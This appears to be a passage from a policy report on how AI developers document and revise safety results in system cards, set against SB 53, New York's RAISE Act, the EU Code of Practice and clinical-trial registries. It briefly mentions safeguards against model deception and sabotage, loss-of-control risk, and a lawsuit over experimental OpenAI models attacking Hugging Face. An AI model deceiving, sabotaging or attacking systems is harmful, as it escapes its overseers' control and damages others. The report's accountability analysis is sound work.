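| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Political even-handedness, honesty |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Election integrity, harmful requests to agents, prompt injection |

All three also have a section on catastrophic risks, but otherwise they have no topic in common. For example, a customer choosing between Opus and Sonnet can't use these summaries to compare the models' election-related results.

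Comparisons within a summary are often better. In the Haiku 5.5 entry, Anthropic reports that the model refused 84.3% of harmful coding requests, compared with 66.6% for Haiku 4.5, 85.2% for Sonnet 5.5 and 81.0% for Opus 5.5. Each of the 61 requests was run ten times. Anthropic also reports how often the models helped with permitted requests.

A few results can be compared across entries. On conversations about suicide and self-harm, Opus 4.8 scored 85% in both the Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 summaries. The matching scores suggest that the test had not changed, unless Anthropic copied the score from the earlier summary. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 both scored 90%, so they probably handle these conversations about equally well by this measure.

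Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but they have separate entries with different tests. The Mythos entry includes results on attacking software and designing proteins, and the Fable entry covers self-harm and attacks on models that operate a computer. This fits the ways people use the two products, but a reader who opens only one entry misses the tests that appear only in the other. Anthropic does state in both entries that the model is the same.

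The standard rows have changed too. From 2025 until July 2026, the summaries gave each model's knowledge cutoff, the date up to which its training data is most reliable. The September and October entries omit it. Some text also seems to be left over from earlier entries. For example, the introduction to the Sonnet 5 results attributes them to the "Claude 4.8 system card" but links to the Sonnet 5 card. Such mistakes are easy to make when staff condense long documents, and they are another reason to cite the card itself.

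### Google's model cards

Google's documentation drew a different complaint in 2025. Lovely wrote that the company went weeks without publishing a safety report for its flagship model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that its first attempt, in April, was light on details. Google had released the model as a preview in March, so for those weeks people could use it but had no official results to compare with its predecessor's. A later card can fill the gap in the record, but too late for anyone who had to decide in March whether to use the preview.

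Google's card for Gemini 3, released later that year, covers more topics. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) describes the card's detailed sections on training data, model design, sustainability, safety tests and the risks of the most advanced models. These headings make information about Gemini 3 easier to find, but they don't show whether a safety score is comparable with one for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

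Careful citation is more important for preview releases, because a developer may revise the card as the preview becomes a finished product. Readers can learn from the card's "last updated" date when it was last edited, but not whether the developer fixed a typo, replaced a score or switched to a newer model.

### Scoring documentation across companies

Several research groups have tried to rate this kind of documentation on a common scale. Mamirov and colleagues examined documents for five leading models, including Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, along with 100 model cards from Hugging Face. They found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, and information about tests under 52.

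They then built a 100-point scoring system. A program searches the web for documentation on each topic, and three language models label that documentation as detailed, merely mentioned or absent by majority vote. Rating 50 models this way cost less than $3. The group reports that xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored around 80%, while most providers scored below 60%.

The biggest losses were in reporting on deception (148 of 200 possible points, or 74%), hallucinations (124, or 62%) and child safety (116, or 58%). Each topic is worth 4 points for each of the 50 models.

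These scores measure how much a company's documentation covers, not how well its documents can be compared. The history of changes between a model's versions is worth 1 point out of 100, so a company could publish no version history, replace every test between releases and still score 99. The scores also depend on what the search finds and how language models judge it. The paper refers to 23 subsections, but its scoring table lists 36. The ratings are useful for spotting missing topics, but less useful for deciding whether Anthropic's documentation is better than Google's.

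Naming the exact snapshot tested, as only Anthropic did in Abraham and Bucknall's review, matters more for comparing versions than another hundred pages would.

A longer system card gives Anthropic room to describe its methods, report weaknesses and keep older tests next to new ones. But even Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews system cards, admits in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) to skipping parts of the 319-page card and skimming what had changed little since the last few. This is a reasonable way to read, but it makes a small regression in a familiar test easy to miss.

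A short table with the same tests in every card would help more than cutting the card to 50 pages. It could list the new model, its predecessor and the exact version of each test, and mark any score Anthropic copied from an earlier card. If Anthropic dropped a test, it could keep the row for one more release and explain why. Mamirov and colleagues suggest going further and publishing the main facts in a standard format that software can read. An outsider could then compare two long cards without searching each by hand for the same test.

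## Rules for keeping earlier versions, in AI law and clinical trials

California and the European Union both regulate how the largest AI developers document their models, but neither requires a public table like that, and both let a developer replace a system card without keeping the earlier version online. The rule for clinical trials in the United States is stricter. Researchers can update a trial's entry in the national registry, but every earlier version stays public.

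### California's transparency reports

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), applies to "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report on its website by the time it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one.

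The transparency report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their safety framework. A system card that contains all this counts as a transparency report.

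The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. Most of the scores compared so far are unrelated to such incidents, so a developer could stop reporting hallucinations, flattery and self-harm and still comply.

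### When a point release needs a report

SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a change is big enough to require a new report, and they must follow those frameworks. This spares them from writing a report for every trivial update, but it also lets them choose a threshold that few updates will reach.

Under the Act, a point release built on a frontier model is also a frontier model, even if it took little extra training, because the 10²⁶ total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning. It is unclear whether such a release counts as a new model, a substantially modified one or neither.

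GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI updated twice under the same name, is a good test of the phrase, assuming it is large enough for the Act to apply. Its score on gore rose from 0.604 to 0.827 by the June version. Someone who considers that a substantial change would expect a report in June. OpenAI could reasonably argue that the risk summaries weren't required, because the Act is about catastrophic risk and a model's handling of gory stories has no bearing on that. But the seven basic facts are due whenever a developer substantially modifies a model, whatever the risk.

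OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU's rules, doesn't use the phrase "substantially modified". The closest passage describes "lighter-touch" tests that OpenAI may run when it releases an updated model, partly to decide whether its report needs an update. The passage doesn't specify how large a change has to be to require an update.

Anthropic has argued that developers should update their system cards when they substantially modify a model. A duty to update a card could still allow developers to overwrite the earlier version.

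### Whether old reports must stay online

SB 53 sets no minimum period for keeping a transparency report available, though a court might decide that a company that deletes a report the next day hasn't published it. The Act's only retention rule concerns redactions. A developer that removes trade secrets or security-sensitive details must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the full text for five years.

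In California, a large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't have to give a reason when it changes a score or drops a test from its next report.

The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This ban could cover a misleading edit to a system card, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

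*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a system in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the companies' claims. Checking a claim is harder if the company can replace it before the government checks it.

### Two complaints against OpenAI

One of the first public complaints under SB 53 was about a point release. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards required by its own policy, the Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) describes both sides' arguments in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The framework calls for protections against deception and sabotage by a model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that it needs these protections only if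 the model can also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It admitted that the framework was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the model's system card.

The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked this ability, because an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. OpenAI has said it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on indirect tests and expert judgment. The group also argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before releasing the model.

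In Nolan's account, the two sides disagreed about what OpenAI's framework meant, and neither argued that GPT-5.3-Codex was too small a change to need a report. OpenAI had explained its reading of the framework in a separate document. SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the modified framework with a justification if that explanation materially changed it, but not if the explanation only clarified the existing text.

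The second complaint was about missing results. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project alleged in September that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. The Frontier Governance Framework sets out risk tiers from 1 to 3 for cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and covers harmful manipulation without defining tiers for it. OpenAI's system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra don't mention the tiers.

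The framework is less definite than the complaint suggests, because OpenAI did not plainly promise to publish a tier for every model. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and that its approach to manipulation is still exploratory. Readers can work out the tier for cyberattacks themselves, because the descriptions of tiers 2 and 3 closely follow those of High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework.

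The complaint is stronger on loss of control. The Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for this risk, although the framework's self-improvement category partly overlaps with it. In the newer framework, OpenAI wrote that it currently estimates this risk. SB 53 requires a summary of any such assessment and its results, even if the company doesn't express them as a tier. OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it complied and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

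Only California's attorney general can enforce these rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In February the office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and neither complaint appears to have led to a public case under SB 53.

California sued OpenAI in November over its experimental models' attack on Hugging Face. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair-competition and nuisance law, not SB 53. The attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In August, OpenAI had asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, but none of the changes it requested concerned old reports.

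### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will apply from January 2027. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how the state rewrote the act in March 2026 to follow California's law closely. Both laws require a transparency report for a new or substantially modified frontier model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the same duty as in California to explain in a framework when a modification is large enough to require a report.

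The main difference for point releases is that New York is creating an office to carry out its Act, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that this office can adopt rules. The office could try to define "substantially modified", which would give companies and readers a common threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to three definitions in that state's Act, but "substantially modified" isn't one of them.

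### Ten years in the European Union

The European Union has an explicit rule for keeping earlier versions, but the rule does not make them public. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep their technical documentation up to date. A voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, specifies how. Under its main commitment, reproduced in AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, signatories update the documentation when relevant information changes, including for new versions of the same model, and keep the previous versions until ten years after the model went on the market.

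The ten years run from the model's release, not from each update. For a model released in August 2025, the developer must keep the first version of the documentation until August 2035, no matter when it replaces that version. This should be long enough for almost any comparison, because companies replace their models quickly.

Access is more limited. The Code encourages developers to consider making the information public but does not require it. The *Model Documentation Form* that accompanies the Code, reproduced by IBF Solutions, marks each item for one or more of three audiences. Companies that build the model into their own products receive their part without asking. The EU's AI Office receives its part only on request, and national authorities must request theirs through the AI Office.

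The form is also a poor substitute for a system card. Its subjects include licensing, technical specifications, uses, data, computing power and energy, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Results on severe risks belong in a separate Model Report. OpenAI checks every six months whether to update this report for its most capable models, and sooner if it has reason to think a model's risks are no longer acceptable. It skips the six-month update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code. OpenAI released new flagship models in July, September and November 2026, so a six-month check on the July model would come after two successors had been released.

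A European regulator investigating how a model's documentation changed could therefore ask for versions that a journalist or researcher has no right to see.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Outside ratings could give companies a reason to do more than the law requires. The best-known is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. It scores each developer on 100 yes-or-no indicators. In the first edition, three concerned updates: whether the developer disclosed how it numbers versions, published a change log for the model, and had a policy for retiring old models.

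These three indicators cover the model, not its documentation, so a company could earn all three points with a good software changelog even if it edited its system card without notice.

The December 2025 edition gave the developers an average of 40 points, down from 58 in May 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The fall in the average is hard to interpret because the researchers had introduced new indicators and rated some companies, including xAI and DeepSeek, for the first time. It reflects changes in both the developers' behavior and the test, as differences between two system cards often do.

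The index makes individual scores easy to check, because Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* pairs each score with the disclosure behind it. For example, OpenAI scored 0 on how it acquires training data. The evidence was a sentence from the o3 system card that lists only broad types of sources, such as public information from the internet and material from partners.

### How a trial registry keeps its history

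Medicine faced a similar problem earlier. Clinical trials usually measure several outcomes, such as survival, pain and time in hospital. If researchers choose which one to emphasize after seeing the data, a useless drug can look effective. As with OpenAI's eight content categories, the risk of at least one false alarm grows with each comparison. If each of 20 independent outcomes has a 5% risk, the overall risk is about 64%.

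Researchers are supposed to name the outcomes they will measure in a public registry before they enroll the first patient. The largest registry is ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US National Library of Medicine opened in 2000. Each trial has a permanent number and a page that its sponsor must keep current. Plans often change for good reasons, such as when a hospital drops out or a measurement turns out to be unreliable.

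The registry keeps every old version of a record when it adds a new one. A "record history" tab lists the versions by date and shows which sections changed. Readers can open any version or compare two side by side, with additions and deletions marked. The 2007 US law that expanded mandatory registration also prohibits updates from removing earlier information and requires that users be able to track the changes.

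| Record | How long earlier versions last | Who can see them | Reason for changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report, California | no rule, except five years for redacted text | no rule | only for redactions |
| Safety framework, California | no rule | no rule | required for material changes |
| Model documentation, EU Code | until ten years after the model's release | the AI Office, on request | no rule in the main commitment |
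| ClinicalTrials.gov | permanently | anyone | generally not required |

The last column shows a weakness of the registry, which requires sponsors to explain why they stopped a trial early but not why they replaced its main outcome. The history shows when the outcome changed, but readers still have to find out whether the researchers had already seen the results.

### The COMPare project

The COMPare project tested how well this system works in practice. Goldacre and colleagues at the University of Oxford published the results in the journal *Trials* in 2019. They checked all 67 trials published over six weeks in five leading medical journals, comparing the outcomes in each article with those the researchers had specified before the trial began. They took the prespecified outcomes from a pre-trial protocol if one was public, as it was for 29 trials, and from the registry for the rest.

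On average, the articles correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes, the main ones a trial is designed to measure, and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without labelling them as new. The team found discrepancies that needed correcting in 58 trials (87%).

The team wrote to the journal about each of the 58. The journals published 23 of the letters, after a median delay of 99 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, a reporting guideline under which authors should disclose and explain any change of outcomes.

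Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine*, one of the five, objected that COMPare compared articles with the earliest plan and so ignored later amendments that might be legitimate. This is a fair warning against treating every discrepancy as misconduct. But the project's complaint was that readers hadn't been told about the changes, and someone who reads only the article won't see an amendment in a registry.

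COMPare could measure outcome switching because the old trial plans still existed. Authors, reviewers and editors had access to the same plans, but the switching still happened. Finding it required checking 67 articles by hand, and journals did not publish most of the letters COMPare sent about it.

### Checking system cards the same way

A trial registration is a plan that researchers write before they have results, whereas developers write system cards after testing. No AI developer has promised to repeat every test in its next card, but readers might reasonably expect the new card to cover what the previous one did, and they can compare the two.

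The GPT-5 card had results on 18 of the subjects compared earlier. This is how OpenAI dealt with them in the next two releases:

| Treatment of the 18 subjects | GPT-5.1 addendum | GPT-5.2 update |
|---|---|---|
| New scores | 3 | 12 |
| Dropped, with a reason | 1 | 1 |
| Covered by reference to an earlier card | 2 | 1 |
| Conclusion or summary without scores | 2 | 1 |
| Not mentioned | 10 | 3 |

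The count treats all subjects as equally important, and some of the 12 new scores in the GPT-5.2 update come from different or fewer tests. It also can't show whether OpenAI left out a test's result or never ran the test. COMPare had the same difficulty with outcomes missing from an article. But the count takes only a few minutes once someone has lined up the documents, and it identifies the ten subjects on which a reader of the GPT-5.1 addendum should ask for more.

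### What developers could adopt, and what it would cost

A permanent address for each version is the easiest feature to copy. The main link could lead to the latest card, and each earlier card could have its own numbered address. Storage costs almost nothing, and a banner can warn readers that a version is out of date, as one already does on OpenAI's o3 page.

The greater drawback is that mistakes stay visible, and critics or opposing lawyers can quote them. SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith limits that risk, although it doesn't protect a company under other laws. A developer will occasionally need to withdraw a passage completely, for example because it turns out to help people make a weapon. California's rule on redactions is a good model. The developer could remove the passage, state what kind of information it contained and keep the original privately.

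Dated change logs take more work because someone has to decide which changes matter and write each entry. OpenAI wrote six entries for the GPT-6 Astra card in its first month, and Anthropic sometimes logs changes to a single word, so the work is evidently manageable for both. OpenAI has also promised a change log with justifications for material updates to its Frontier Governance Framework. Printing the old and new scores in each entry would add a line or two. Software can produce the comparison automatically, which would also catch edits staff forgot to log, such as those described earlier.

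If a developer keeps a dropped test's row for one more release, the row could give a short reason in place of a new score: saturated, replaced, too expensive, or not relevant to this model. This would have added about ten lines to the four-page GPT-5.1 addendum. The last published score should stay next to the reason, because readers need it to judge whether a test was saturated, as a score of 0.99 would suggest.

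Some reasons for dropping a test would be embarrassing, and outsiders couldn't verify all of them. The rule could also discourage developers from publishing new tests, since they would have to explain dropping any of them later. Limiting that duty to a single release would keep it small, and developers could label a test as experimental from the start if they didn't expect to repeat it.
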